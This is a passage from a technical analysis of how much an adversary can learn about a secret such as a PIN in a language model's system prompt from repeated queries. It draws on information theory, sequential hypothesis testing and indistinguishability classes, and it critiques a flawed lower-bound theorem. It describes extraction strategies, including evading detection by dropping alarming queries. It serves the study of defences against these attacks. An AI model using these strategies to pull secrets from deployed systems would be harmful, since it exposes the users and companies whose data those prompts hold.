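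Mutual information is the same in all three cases, but the chance of guessing the PIN in one try varies by a factor of 57. The spread is far greater with longer secrets. Smith's 2009 paper, excerpted in Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025), compares two programs that handle a random secret. For a 64-bit secret, the first program outputs the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, which leaks 8.17 bits. The second always outputs the last 9 bits. The second leaks more by mutual information, but an adversary who sees its output has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the secret.

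Smith concluded that remaining uncertainty is a poor guide to the threat from a single guess, and proposed replacing it with min-entropy leakage, which measures the change in guessing probability directly. Fano's inequality is nearly exact for the program that leaks everything one time in eight, provided the secret is long, but it is very loose for a program that always leaks the same few bits. A defender who knows only how many bits leaked has to plan for the highest guessing probability that number allows. For long secrets, this means that an adversary who learns half of the bits may be getting the whole secret about half of the time. For a random 128-bit key with 64 bits leaked, Fano's inequality caps the probability of guessing the key at 50.8%.

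### Several guesses, and a way to check them

One guess is the right test if a wrong answer ends the attack. Many adversaries can try again, for instance at a cash machine that allows three attempts. They need some way to check a guess, and the best plan is to try the candidates in order of posterior probability. Smith noted that m guesses succeed with at most m times the probability of one. How close an adversary gets to that limit depends on the shape of the posterior:

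| What the model does | One guess | Three guesses | 100 guesses | Average number of guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals two digits | 1% | 3% | 100% | 50.5 |
| Reveals the whole PIN half the time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 2,501 |
| States a PIN that is right 57.4% of the time | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 2,131 |

If the adversary has three attempts, the model that always reveals two digits is by far the safest of the three. With 51 or more attempts, it is more dangerous than the model that reveals everything half the time, and with 100 the adversary is certain to get the PIN. Which leak is worst therefore depends on how many guesses the adversary has. If a thief can test PINs against a stolen encrypted file at full computer speed, the differences hardly matter, because trying all 10,000 PINs is quick even without a leak.

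The last column of the table gives the guesswork, which *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) defines as the smallest expected number of questions of the form "Is S equal to s?" needed to get a yes. This assumes the adversary remembers which candidates have failed. Without that memory, finding one of 100 equally likely PINs takes 100 guesses on average instead of 50.5.

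Entropy gives a lower limit on this number. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the expected number of guesses is at least 2^H/4 + 1. The proof rests on the fact that, among all distributions with a given average number of guesses, a geometric one has the highest entropy. In a geometric distribution, each candidate is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Rioul (2021), in *Variations on a Theme by Massey*, improved the limit to

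expected guesses > 2^(H(S|X))/e + 1/2

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. This version has no minimum entropy and applies directly to the uncertainty that remains after an observation. For 6.64 bits it gives 37.3 guesses, compared with 26 from Massey's formula. The true value is 50.5 if the adversary always has 100 equally likely candidates.

In the other direction, Massey found that there is no limit. The expected number of guesses can be arbitrarily large even when the entropy is arbitrarily close to zero. His construction gives one candidate nearly all the probability and spreads the rest over a very large number of others. Suppose the favourite has probability 99.9901%, and 999,999 alternatives share the remaining 0.0099% equally. The entropy is only 0.0034 bits, but the expected number of guesses is 50.5, the same as for a PIN with two digits missing, which has 6.64 bits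 of entropy. Nearly all of that average comes from the rare cases where the favourite is wrong and the adversary has to search through about half a million alternatives. An adversary who makes only one guess would still succeed 99.9901% of the time.

Massey's result needs an unlimited supply of candidates, and a four-digit PIN doesn't have one. With M candidates, the expected number of guesses is at most

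1 + H(S|X) × (M − 1) / (2 log₂ M)

This follows from treating the ranked posterior as a mixture of uniform distributions over the top candidate, the top two, the top three and so on. A uniform distribution over k candidates has an entropy of log₂ k and needs (k − 1)/2 guesses beyond the first on average. The number of extra guesses per bit grows with k, so it is largest when k = M. Mixing the distributions cannot raise it further, because entropy is concave. For a PIN, the limit is 376 extra guesses per remaining bit. The model that reveals everything half the time, which leaves an average of 2,501 guesses, reaches this limit exactly. Massey's warning therefore applies mostly to secrets such as passwords and free text, where the number of candidates has no obvious limit.

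An answer that leaks little about the secret can still greatly shorten the search for something that depends on it. Kurri and colleagues find that if an answer rules out even one previously possible candidate for the secret, there is no limit to how much it can reduce the guesswork for some quantity that depends on the secret. Suppose an employee's second password is a long random string if the PIN begins with 7, and blank otherwise. Learning that the PIN doesn't begin with 7 leaks only 0.15 bits about the PIN, but it reduces a potentially very long search for the second password to one guess. The longer the random string, the greater the reduction.

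Bits correspond much more closely to the number of questions an adversary needs when each question can ask whether the secret belongs to any chosen set of candidates. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides from École Polytechnique, describes this kind of adversary. The best strategy is to split the remaining probability as evenly as possible each time, and the expected number of questions is then approximately the entropy. With 100 PINs left, an adversary needs 6.72 such questions on average, close to the 6.64 bits that remain. A cash machine only accepts or rejects one PIN at a time, but a language model can answer questions about sets if the adversary finds a wording that gets a truthful reply.

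When a secret is long, its entropy is easier to compute than the expected number of guesses needed to find it. *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy* (Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that infer an encryption key from a chip's power consumption. Computing the exact expected number of guesses for a 16-byte key would require sorting 2¹²⁸ probabilities, which no computer can do. But the attack yields a separate list of probabilities for each byte, and the entropies of independent parts add up, so sixteen short sums are enough to give a lower limit on the expected number of guesses. The paper also proves that Rioul's formula is the best possible of its type as entropy grows. On the paper's data, the formula gave a tighter limit than a rival method when more than about 120 bits of guessing work remained and a looser one below that, so the entropy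 limit is least informative about the keys that an attack has weakened most.

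## When nearly the whole secret can be extracted

A conversation with transcript X leaks the whole secret S when I(S;X) = H(S). This happens exactly when the transcript determines the secret with probability one. Since I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X), I(S;X) equals H(S) exactly when H(S|X) is zero. H(S|X) is the average entropy of the secret after the transcript is seen. Entropy is never negative, so this average is zero exactly when every transcript that can occur leaves zero entropy, which means that a single candidate has all the probability.

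Full extraction means that no transcript in the table of probabilities is possible under two different secrets. If there is any chance that the model will refuse every query in the same words whatever the PIN, the leakage is less than H(S). Noisy answers also leave some uncertainty, even when they all agree. If an adversary asks in ten separate sessions whether the first digit is 5 or higher, each reply has a 90% chance of being right, and all ten replies agree, the odds that they are right are about 3.5 billion to one.

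### Near-complete extraction

The practical target is near-complete extraction, which leaves close to zero bits of uncertainty. The remainder has to be measured in bits because the same percentage can leave very different amounts of uncertainty. An adversary who has learned 99% of a random 128-bit key has 1.28 bits left, and the best guess is right at least 41% of the time. Learning 99% of a document with 50,000 bits of entropy leaves 500 bits. If every transcript leaves that much, spread evenly over the candidates, the adversary still has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible versions of the document to choose from.

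Balashov and colleagues also define a breach by the uncertainty that remains, but they describe one simulated attack by the percentage recovered, saying that the attacker reconstructs a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. If this means that 50 words are wrong, and any 50 positions are equally likely, it takes about 230 bits just to specify where the errors are. The errors would hardly matter to an attacker who wanted the gist of the report, but they could include all the sales figures, leaving an attacker who wanted those with nothing.

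A secret can be unsafe even when the remaining uncertainty is large, because that uncertainty is an average over conversations. If a model reveals all of a 50,000-bit document in 99 conversations out of 100 and nothing in the other one, the average remaining uncertainty is 500 bits.

### Indistinguishable secrets

Boreale and Pampaloni worked out how much an adversary with unlimited queries can learn from a system without memory. Their theorem needs the following conditions:

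- The sets of possible secrets, queries and answers are all finite.
- The secret stays the same throughout.
- For each query there is a fixed table of answer probabilities, and every answer is a fresh random draw from the row for the actual secret, whatever happened earlier.
- The adversary knows the tables and the prior, and can ask any query as often as it likes.

Two secrets are indistinguishable if every finite strategy produces the same distribution of transcripts for both. Checking this looks like an endless task, since there are infinitely many strategies. But without memory, the probability of a transcript is just the product of the probabilities of its answers. It is therefore enough to compare the secrets one query at a time. Secrets s and s′ are indistinguishable exactly when

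P(o | s, q) = P(o | s′, q) for every query q and every answer o.

This sorts the secrets into classes whose members behave identically. Write [S] for the class that contains the secret. The theorem is that the greatest leakage over all strategies, of any length, is

I(S;[S]) = H(S) − H(S|[S]) = H([S])

The adversary can identify the secret's class with certainty, or arbitrarily close to it, but can learn nothing about which member of the class the secret is. With K classes, the limit on leakage is at most log₂ K bits, and some prior reaches that value. Nearly the whole secret can be extracted when H(S|[S]), the entropy of the secret given its class, is close to zero, for instance when each secret is in a separate class.

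One of Boreale and Pampaloni's examples is a hospital table with ten anonymous records. An attacker wants to know which record belongs to John Doe, and can ask a truthful source for his postcode, age and discharge date. Two records match on all three, and so do another two, so the ten records form eight classes, six with one record and two with two. If all ten records are equally likely, the attacker starts with 3.32 bits of uncertainty and can learn at most 2.92. The remaining 0.4 bits may be what matters most, because one pair consists of a patient with heart disease and a patient with flu, and the attacker can't tell which of them is John Doe if he is in that pair.

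In a second version of the example, the source adds −1, 0 or +1 to the age at random each time the attacker asks. The best strategy with two queries then extracts about 2.4 bits. But each age still produces a different distribution of answers, so the classes are the same as before and the attacker can still approach the limit of 2.92 bits by asking more queries.

### Why the limit holds

The first half of the proof shows that no strategy can do better than H([S]). Suppose the adversary is told the class before the conversation starts. Any given transcript is equally probable under every candidate in the class, so by Bayes' rule it leaves their relative odds unchanged. The adversary therefore ends with H(S|[S]) bits of uncertainty whatever the answers are. An adversary who isn't told the class can't do better on average, because extra information never raises average uncertainty.

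The other half needs a strategy that reaches the limit, such as having the adversary repeatedly go through a list of all the queries. Over many rounds, the share of each answer to each query approaches its probability under the actual secret. Any two secrets in different classes give different answer probabilities for at least one query, so the shares eventually distinguish them.

Boreale and Pampaloni make this precise with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each secret, they define a set of transcripts whose answer frequencies have a small divergence from that secret's tables. If the permitted divergence is small enough, the sets for different classes do not overlap. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that a transcript falls outside its own secret's set goes to zero, and the posterior concentrates on the right class.

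This strategy's queries don't depend on earlier answers, so fixed and adaptive strategies have the same maximum leakage, although an adaptive one may reach it much sooner. Boreale and Pampaloni also prove a bound on the difference in speed. An adaptive strategy that makes at most T queries, chosen from k different ones, leaks no more than a fixed list of kT queries that includes each of the k queries T times. If the answers involve no chance, the list needs each query only once.

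Leakage plateaus whether or not it is measured in bits, because the theorem holds for any continuous, concave measure of uncertainty. In the hospital example, even with unlimited queries, the attacker can name the right record only 80% of the time. In *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024) proved that a wide family of measures, including min-entropy leakage, approach a limit in the same way when an adversary collects independent answers to one repeated query.

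### Why a positive capacity is not enough

Balashov and colleagues argue that an attacker with unlimited queries can extract the secret even if each query has only a small capacity C, because N queries could leak up to N × C bits. The bound is correct, but an upper limit on leakage can't show that the attacker gets that much.

Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, that adding up the leakage of separate answers gives a weak bound, because the sum usually grows without limit as answers accumulate, while the true leakage cannot. For independent answers to one repeated query, they prove that the true leakage approaches the entropy of the secret's class and that the gap shrinks exponentially. The next section uses the rate at which it shrinks to count queries.

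Suppose a model's answers depend only on the first two digits of a random four-digit PIN, and it truthfully names either digit when asked. Each of these queries has a capacity of 3.32 bits, so after five queries N × C is 16.6 bits, more than the entropy of the whole PIN. The actual leakage reaches 6.64 bits after one query for each digit and stays there, because the answers can only divide the 10,000 PINs into 100 classes of 100 PINs that share their first two digits.

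The gap can be far larger. Suppose a model truthfully answers whether the PIN is 0000, and otherwise behaves identically for all PINs. The capacity of that question is 1 bit, because an adversary who thought 0000 had a 50% chance would learn a full bit from the answer. But the model's answers divide the PINs into only two classes, 0000 and the other 9,999, so an adversary with a uniform prior learns 0.0015 bits from the first answer and nothing from later ones.

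A company can create a plateau on purpose by keeping part of the secret out of the prompt. If an assistant needs only the last four digits of a card number to identify a customer's card, and has no access to the rest, no conversation can extract more about the number than those four digits reveal.

Leakage can also stay below the whole secret when a system draws its noise once and reuses it. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which half of the participants have a criminal record, and the organisers reverse each person's answer with probability 1/6 before releasing it. One released answer leaks 0.35 bits about the participant. If the organisers decide afresh whether to reverse the answer for every release, an adversary can collect many releases and take the majority answer. In the long run that answer is almost certainly right, and the leakage approaches 1 bit. If the organisers store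 the altered answer and release it every time, the leakage stays at 0.35 bits and the adversary's best guess is right five times in six, however many releases there are.

Storing the answer breaks the condition that each answer is a fresh draw. The adversary can learn the altered answer in full but can never see anything else. The same would be true if a model's system prompt contained a garbled copy of a number instead of the number itself.

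For their conclusion to follow, Balashov and colleagues need every pair of secrets to be distinguishable and the randomness to be fresh. Under these conditions it holds however small the differences between the secrets are. Making the answers for two PINs nearly the same therefore only delays the adversary, and a defence must make them exactly the same to limit what can be extracted.

The paper also gives another version of the argument, in which every answer leaks at least b bits and the attacker therefore needs on the order of H(S)/b queries. This holds as long as each answer adds at least b bits to what the earlier ones revealed. For the model that knows only two digits, further answers add nothing once those digits, half the PIN, have leaked.

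### What is possible and what is practical

A real adversary may come nowhere near a limit that assumes unlimited queries. For example, a login screen that accepts or rejects one four-digit PIN at a time separates every pair of PINs, because entering one of them gets a different response depending on which of the two is correct. Each PIN therefore forms its own class, and the maximum leakage is the full 13.29 bits.

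Yet 100 different guesses at a random PIN leak only about 0.15 bits. There is a 1% chance that one of them is right, which gives the adversary all 13.29 bits, and a 99% chance that all of them fail, which removes 100 candidates and is worth 0.0145 bits. The average is

0.01 × 13.29 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.147 bits.

After 5,000 guesses the leakage is 7.14 bits, and to be certain of the PIN the adversary may need 9,999.

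A model that truthfully answers any yes-or-no question about the PIN has the same classes and the same maximum leakage, but 14 answers are enough to extract the PIN. Thirteen are too few because they can distinguish only 8,192 PINs. The adversary can choose all its questions in advance by asking for each of the 14 digits of the PIN written in binary. Both systems permit full extraction, but the other system may need about 700 times as many queries.

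| System | Classes of PINs | Maximum leakage | Queries that guarantee the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully answers whether the PIN is 0000 | 2 | 0.0015 bits | 1 |
| Truthfully names the first two digits, one at a time | 100 | 6.64 bits | 2 |
| Accepts or rejects one PIN at a time | 10,000 | 13.29 bits | 9,999 |
| Truthfully answers any yes-or-no question | 10,000 | 13.29 bits | 14 |

For some systems, an adversary who adapts can extract the secret much faster. Boreale and Pampaloni give the example of a secret bit in one of N envelopes, where every other envelope contains a note with the number of the right one. An adversary who reads the first note needs to open at most two envelopes. One who chooses the envelopes in advance has to include all N to be sure of finding the bit. The two strategies have the same maximum leakage, but with a million envelopes only the adaptive one is practical.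 The factor of k in the comparison between fixed and adaptive strategies can therefore make a large difference for a language model, where k could be the number of different prompts that fit in the input.

Finding the right query can be hard even for an adversary who knows exactly how the system works. Boreale and Pampaloni describe a system that holds one secret bit and takes a list of true-or-false values as its query. If the values satisfy a certain logical formula, the system outputs the bit, and otherwise it always outputs 0. The maximum leakage is the whole bit if some list of values satisfies the formula, and zero if none does. Deciding whether any query leaks anything is therefore NP-hard in general, because it requires solving the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The maximum in the theorem is what an adversary who tries every query can extract,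 but a real adversary may never find a query that works.

### Systems with memory

The theorem about classes covers a system that starts afresh for each query. Mestel studied a single long interaction with a system whose state carries over from one step to the next. The system has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and inputs fully determine its next state and outputs. One user, Alice, acts in secret. Another user, Bob, tries to work out what she did from the outputs he receives, and he may choose his inputs based on the outputs he has already seen.

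Mestel proved that the maximum amount such a system can leak in n steps grows either no faster than the logarithm of n or in proportion to n. Intermediate rates, such as growth in proportion to the square root of n, are impossible. An algorithm can determine which case applies in time polynomial in the size of the system's description.

The theorem uses min-entropy capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. These systems are deterministic, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different records of the interaction that Bob could end up with, maximized over his strategies. Mutual-information capacity has the same value here, because the leakage is then the entropy of Bob's record, which is largest when all possible records are equally likely. The two leakages can still differ for a particular prior.

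In one of Mestel's examples, a relay passes on one of two messages from Alice to Bob at each step and is then ready for the next. The number of possible records doubles with every step, so 1,000 steps can leak 1,000 bits.

The other example is a scheduler for a resource that Alice and Bob share. Bob has priority until Alice first asks for the resource. Alice then keeps it until she stops using it, and after that Bob has it permanently. Bob can learn only when Alice started and when she stopped. There are about n²/2 ways to choose two steps out of n, so the scheduler leaks at most about 19 bits over 1,000 steps, and doubling the number of steps adds only 2 more bits.

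The theorem relies on a result about counting sequences from a companion paper by Mestel, *Widths of regular and context-free languages* (2017). For finite-state systems, the relevant number of sequences grows either polynomially or exponentially with their length. Taking the logarithm gives leakage that grows logarithmically or linearly, respectively. The paper finds a similar division for context-free languages, which a machine with a stack of unlimited depth can recognise, but no algorithm can determine for every such language which kind of growth it has.

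Mestel suggests treating linear leakage as dangerous and logarithmic leakage as safe. Linear leakage can give an adversary an exponential advantage over guessing a key by brute force, while logarithmic leakage gives at most a polynomial one. This makes sense for long cryptographic keys, but Mestel accepts that it won't suit every case. It doesn't suit a PIN, because the scheduler's 19 bits could encode all 13.29 bits of one if Alice's choice of times depended on the PIN.

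A fixed PIN also differs from Alice's actions in that it contains a finite amount of information. Alice can keep making new choices for as long as the system runs, so the leakage can keep growing. The leakage from a PIN cannot exceed 13.29 bits, even if it grows linearly at first. Whether leakage grows logarithmically or linearly is therefore more informative about a system that handles a stream of new secrets, such as an assistant that reads a user's emails every day.

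### Applying the theorems to language models

A language model with a finite context window, run without random sampling, is technically a finite-state system. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of the same length, there are about 10^500,000 possible contexts, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is useless. Most deployed models also sample their output at random, and Mestel leaves probabilistic systems as an open problem. The theorem about classes is more helpful, provided one checks its conditions.

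When a model has the secret in its prompt, two possible secrets should very rarely produce exactly the same internal state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from this state.

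In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the states for two given prompts as a function of the model's parameters. The function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that randomly chosen parameters have probability zero of landing in. They rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters for which the states differ, and show that training by gradient descent does not move a model into that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

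Two system prompts that differ only in the PIN should therefore produce different internal states, and usually slightly different probabilities for the next token. With unlimited fresh samples, even tiny differences would allow near-complete extraction. The number of samples needed is a separate question, but Fairoze and colleagues recovered most four-digit numbers, which shows that some differences are large enough to exploit.

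Nikolaou and colleagues' result is about internal states, however, and a chatbot's user sees only text. Several steps between the two can produce the same text from secrets that differ inside the model. If the model always picks the most probable token, two PINs that shift the probabilities without changing which token is most probable produce the same reply. A filter that replaces suspicious replies with a standard message produces the same output for every PIN that triggers it.

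Rounding can merge different prompts even within the model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models on large sets of prompts and found no two with the same last-token state, either at full precision or after rounding the internal values to 8 bits. With 4-bit rounding, a modest number of prompts ended up with identical states, mostly in the deeper layers. Two PINs are indistinguishable to a user only if steps like these merge them for every allowed query, which is a much stronger requirement than producing the same reply to one question.

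The condition that each answer uses fresh randomness often fails. A service may store its reply to a prompt and return it to anyone who sends the same prompt again, and a model that always picks the most probable token will normally repeat itself even if nothing is stored. Repeating a prompt then adds nothing, but the adversary can reword the question. If each wording gets its own independent error, a hundred wordings may be nearly as good as a hundred fresh answers to a single wording. Storing replies resembles the survey with stored answers only if all the wordings share the same error.

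A model's answers can also depend on earlier parts of the conversation. In the earlier XOR example, comparing the secrets one answer at a time would put both values of S in the same class, even though the two answers together reveal S. This dependence can help the defender too, when a model repeats an earlier mistake to stay consistent.

An adversary who can open new sessions can get around this problem. If every session starts from the same state with fresh randomness and the same secret, one can treat a whole conversation of limited length as a single query and its transcript as a single answer. All the theorem's conditions then hold again. The classes now group secrets that produce the same distribution of whole conversations, and the adversary can approach H([S]) by repeating conversations instead of questions. This fails if the company changes the secret for each session, since the adversary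 then has only one conversation to learn each PIN. It can also fail if the company updates the model, because the adversary's table of probabilities may then be wrong.

Real adversaries can also make only a limited number of queries. The theorem's upper limit still holds, but the leakage may be far below it, as the login screen illustrates. Balashov and colleagues add that an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to give up the queries most likely to raise an alarm, which may be the most informative ones. If the remaining queries still distinguish every pair of secrets, the maximum leakage stays the same, but the attack takes longer. For example, an adversary who can no longer ask yes-or-no questions about a PIN, but can still have the model check complete guesses, can extract the whole PIN but may need 9,999 queries instead of 14. If some secrets differed only in their answers to an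 abandoned query, they become indistinguishable and the maximum leakage falls.

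## How many queries an extraction needs

A company that allows 50 queries per user needs to know whether 50 are enough to extract the PIN. It can't determine this from the maximum leakage with unlimited queries, but the chain rule and Fano's inequality together give a lower limit on the number of queries needed.

### A lower limit for any strategy

Suppose no answer can add more than L bits to what the adversary already knows, whatever has happened before. By the chain rule, T queries then leak at most LT bits. By the simple form of Fano's inequality, an adversary who names a uniform secret with M possible values, and is wrong with probability e, must have at least (1 − e) log₂ M − 1 bits. Therefore

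T ≥ ((1 − e) log₂ M − 1) / L

For a random PIN and a 5% chance of error, the numerator is 11.6 bits. A truthful yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so the adversary needs at least 12 queries. If each reply is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, it carries at most 0.531 bits and the minimum is 22 queries. If each reply is wrong 40% of the time, it carries at most 0.029 bits and the minimum is about 400. The full version of Fano's inequality raises these minimums slightly, to 13, 24 and 425.

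L has to cover every stage of the conversation, because a query that reveals little at the start can reveal a lot later. Suppose an assistant can read 16 folders, one of which contains a random 16-bit code. The secret is the code and its location, 20 bits in all. As a first query, asking which folder holds the code leaks 4 bits, while opening a folder leaks only 1.34 bits on average, since it is usually empty. But an adversary who asks for the location and then opens that folder learns all 20 bits, because the second query leaks 16 bits once the location is known. Setting L to 4 bits, the larger of the two first-query leaks, would give an incorrect limit of 8 bits for two queries.

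A safe choice for L is the capacity of the most revealing query, because capacity bounds the leakage under every prior, and the posterior after any history is another prior. This bound holds as long as each answer uses fresh randomness.

Capacity can be far too pessimistic, though. The login screen that accepts or rejects one PIN at a time also gives yes-or-no answers with a capacity of 1 bit, so the limit is again 12 queries, but an adversary needs 9,499 tries to reach a 95% chance of success. A better limit exists here because the adversary gains nothing by adapting, since every rejection leads to the next PIN on the list and an acceptance ends the attack. For a fixed list of queries, the total leakage is at most the sum of what each answer leaks on its own, so L can be the opening value of 0.00147 bits. That gives a minimum of about 7,900 queries, much closer to the actual 9,499.

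The limit also doesn't account for how the bits are distributed. After ten truthful yes-or-no answers about a PIN, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of about 80%. But ten such answers can produce only 1,024 different transcripts, each with one best guess, so the adversary can guess at most 1,024 of the 10,000 PINs correctly.

### How close an adversary can get

To come near the limit, the adversary must ask questions whose answers each reveal almost L bits. With truthful yes-or-no answers, each question must split the remaining candidates in half. Thirteen questions give the right PIN only 82% of the time, so an adversary who fixes the number of questions in advance and wants a 95% success rate has to ask 14.

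The average number of questions can be lower, and the limit applies to averages too. An adversary who stops as soon as only one candidate is left needs 13.4 questions on average. If the adversary also guesses at random in 5% of attacks, without asking any questions, the average falls to 12.7. The full version of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 12.3, so no strategy can do much better.

Wrong answers add a second cost. Once the leading candidate has a probability of 90%, no question can split the remaining probability evenly, and each reply adds less than L bits. The adversary then has to keep testing the leader against the rest. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, derive lower limits that include this cost. They generalise a result by Burnashev about sending messages over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrived. The leading terms are

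average T ≈ log₂ M / C + log₂(1/e) / D

where C is the most information one query can carry and D is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers that two secrets give to the same query. The first term is the cost of finding a likely candidate and the second is the cost of becoming sure of it. For the PIN at 5% error, the estimates compare with the simple limit as follows:

| Chance that a reply is wrong | Most bits per reply | Lower limit on queries | Estimate for the best strategy |
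|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 12 | 14 (exact, for a fixed number) |
| 10% | 0.531 | 22 | 27 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 400 | about 490 |

The second term matters more for an adversary who wants near-certainty. With replies that are wrong 10% of the time, cutting the error from 5% to one in a million raises the estimate from 27 queries to 33. The bound from Fano's inequality hardly changes, because however small e becomes, it never requires more than the 13.29 bits in the PIN, which take 25 or 26 replies.

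Naghshvar and Javidi prove that an adaptive strategy can achieve the best possible rate in a noisy search where the chance of a wrong answer doesn't depend on how many candidates the question covers. For other kinds of noise, the rate they can achieve is below the upper limit they can prove. A language model could easily have noise of this other kind, since it may answer "Is the first digit 7?" more reliably than "Is the PIN one of these 5,000 numbers?"

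### Accumulating evidence about one bit

The last stage of such an attack resembles a simpler problem, in which the secret is a single yes or no and the adversary asks the same question in repeated sessions. The standard method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each reply, the adversary multiplies the odds of "yes" by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reply if the secret is "yes" divided by its probability if the secret is "no". The adversary stops once the odds favor either answer strongly enough.

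If replies are wrong 40% of the time, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. For an error rate of 1%, the adversary needs odds of 99 to 1 for one of the answers. Since 1.5¹¹ is 86 and 1.5¹² is 130, the adversary stops when one answer leads by 12. This takes 59 replies on average.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each reply moves the log-odds by log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits, and 60% of replies move them in the right direction, so the average progress is 0.117 bits per reply. This average is the divergence D between the two distributions of replies. Dividing log₂(1/e), which is 6.64 bits, by D gives 57 replies, close to the actual 59.

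The mutual information of one such reply is only 0.029 bits, a quarter of D. Mutual information compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is half as far away as the other distribution. For weak evidence, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quarters the divergence. The adversary therefore needs about log₂(1/e)/(4I) queries when the evidence about a single bit is weak.

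Some of the saving comes from stopping early. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, compare strategies that fix the number of observations in advance with strategies that stop when the evidence is strong enough. They score each strategy by the number of observations it uses plus a penalty for a wrong answer. The lowest achievable score grows with the logarithm of the penalty in both cases, but the constant is smaller for strategies that stop early. When replies are wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote over a fixed number of replies needs about 130 of them for a 1% error rate, more than twice the average of 59 needed when stopping early. The ratio between these two numbers approaches four as the permitted error gets smaller.

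### A theorem that is too strong

*Bits Leaked per Query* (October 2025) contains a theorem that would make extraction much harder than this. It states that every adaptive strategy needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/e) / I_max

queries, where I_max is the most that any single query reveals about the target at the start.

Suppose the secret is a fair bit and the model states it when asked. One query leaks 1 bit and leaves no error. But for an error rate of 1%, the theorem requires at least 6.64 queries, which means seven. That can't be right, because learning a secret that contains only 1 bit can't require 6.64 bits of information.

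Adding noise doesn't rescue the theorem. With a 1% error rate throughout, the figures for a fair bit are:

| Chance that a reply is wrong | Minimum according to the theorem | Majority vote over a fixed number | Stopping early, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 13 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 229 | about 130 | 59 |

The mistake is near the end of the proof, after a correct use of Fano's inequality, which shows that H(S) − N × I_max is at most the uncertainty that an error rate of e allows. The proof then observes that this uncertainty is less than log₂(1/e), which is true for a fair bit if e is below one half. Together, these two statements give

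N × I_max > H(S) − log₂(1/e)

The paper concludes instead that N × I_max ≥ log₂(1/e), which omits the entropy of the secret and reverses the sign of the logarithm. For a fair bit and a 1% error rate, the correct right-hand side is −5.64, which rules out nothing. Using the exact uncertainty, h(0.01) = 0.08 bits, gives N × I_max ≥ 0.92, which a single truthful answer satisfies.

An earlier step in the proof also fails for adaptive strategies. The proof bounds the total leakage by N × I_max, but it defines I_max using the adversary's beliefs before the first query. In the example of the 16 folders, I_max is 4 bits, so the bound for two queries is 8 bits, but they leak 20.

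The paper's version for many possible secrets is on firmer ground. It assumes that the answers are independent draws from the same distribution once the secret is fixed, and it arrives at

N ≥ ((1 − e) log₂ M − 1) / I

This is the limit from the start of this section, with L as the leakage of one query. The derivation treats the leakage of N answers as N × I. Answers can overlap, but the lower limit on the number of queries still holds as long as the total leakage is no more than N × I.

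The paper then replaces the top of the fraction with log₂(1/e), which is valid whenever log₂(1/e) is the smaller of the two. For a PIN, this holds for error rates down to about one in 5,000. But the replacement weakens the result. At 5% error, the minimum information needed about the PIN drops from 11.6 bits to 4.3. For a system prompt with 500 bits of entropy and a 1% error rate, it drops from 494 bits to 6.6. So log₂(1/e)/I is a valid but very weak lower limit for long secrets, and it isn't a valid lower limit for a single-bit secret.

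A companion theorem on how quickly an attacker can succeed has an error in its proof, but its conclusion still holds. The theorem uses the sequential test on a fair bit to show that log₂(1/e)/I queries are enough on average, apart from a constant. The proof puts the ratio of D to mutual information between 1 and 2, but D is always at least twice the mutual information, and about four times as large for weak evidence. A larger D means a faster attack, so the error only makes the result conservative.

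The formula also doesn't contain the sharp transition the paper describes, in which an attacker needs about 1/e queries when almost nothing leaks and only log(1/e) once a small, fixed number of bits leaks per query. For any positive leakage, the number of queries grows with log(1/e), and as the leakage approaches zero, it goes to infinity for every e below 1. If the answers carry no information about a fixed secret, making 1/e queries helps the attacker no more than making one.

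The final version of *Bits Leaked per Query*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has the same theorem and proof. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university, notes that the conference made the paper a Spotlight. The article presents the formula as the minimum number of queries any attacker needs, and recommends rate limits strict enough to keep attackers from reaching that number. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound to analyse an attack on the memory of AI agents.

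Using the formula to set rate limits would be risky. If a model's replies about a one-bit secret are wrong 40% of the time, the formula gives a minimum of 229 queries for 1% error, so a limit of 100 would look safe. But a majority vote over 100 replies would be right about 98% of the time. MBZUAI also gives a simpler rule, that N queries can't give the attacker more than N × I bits. This rule is sound, provided I covers every stage of the attack.

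### Query counts on seven models

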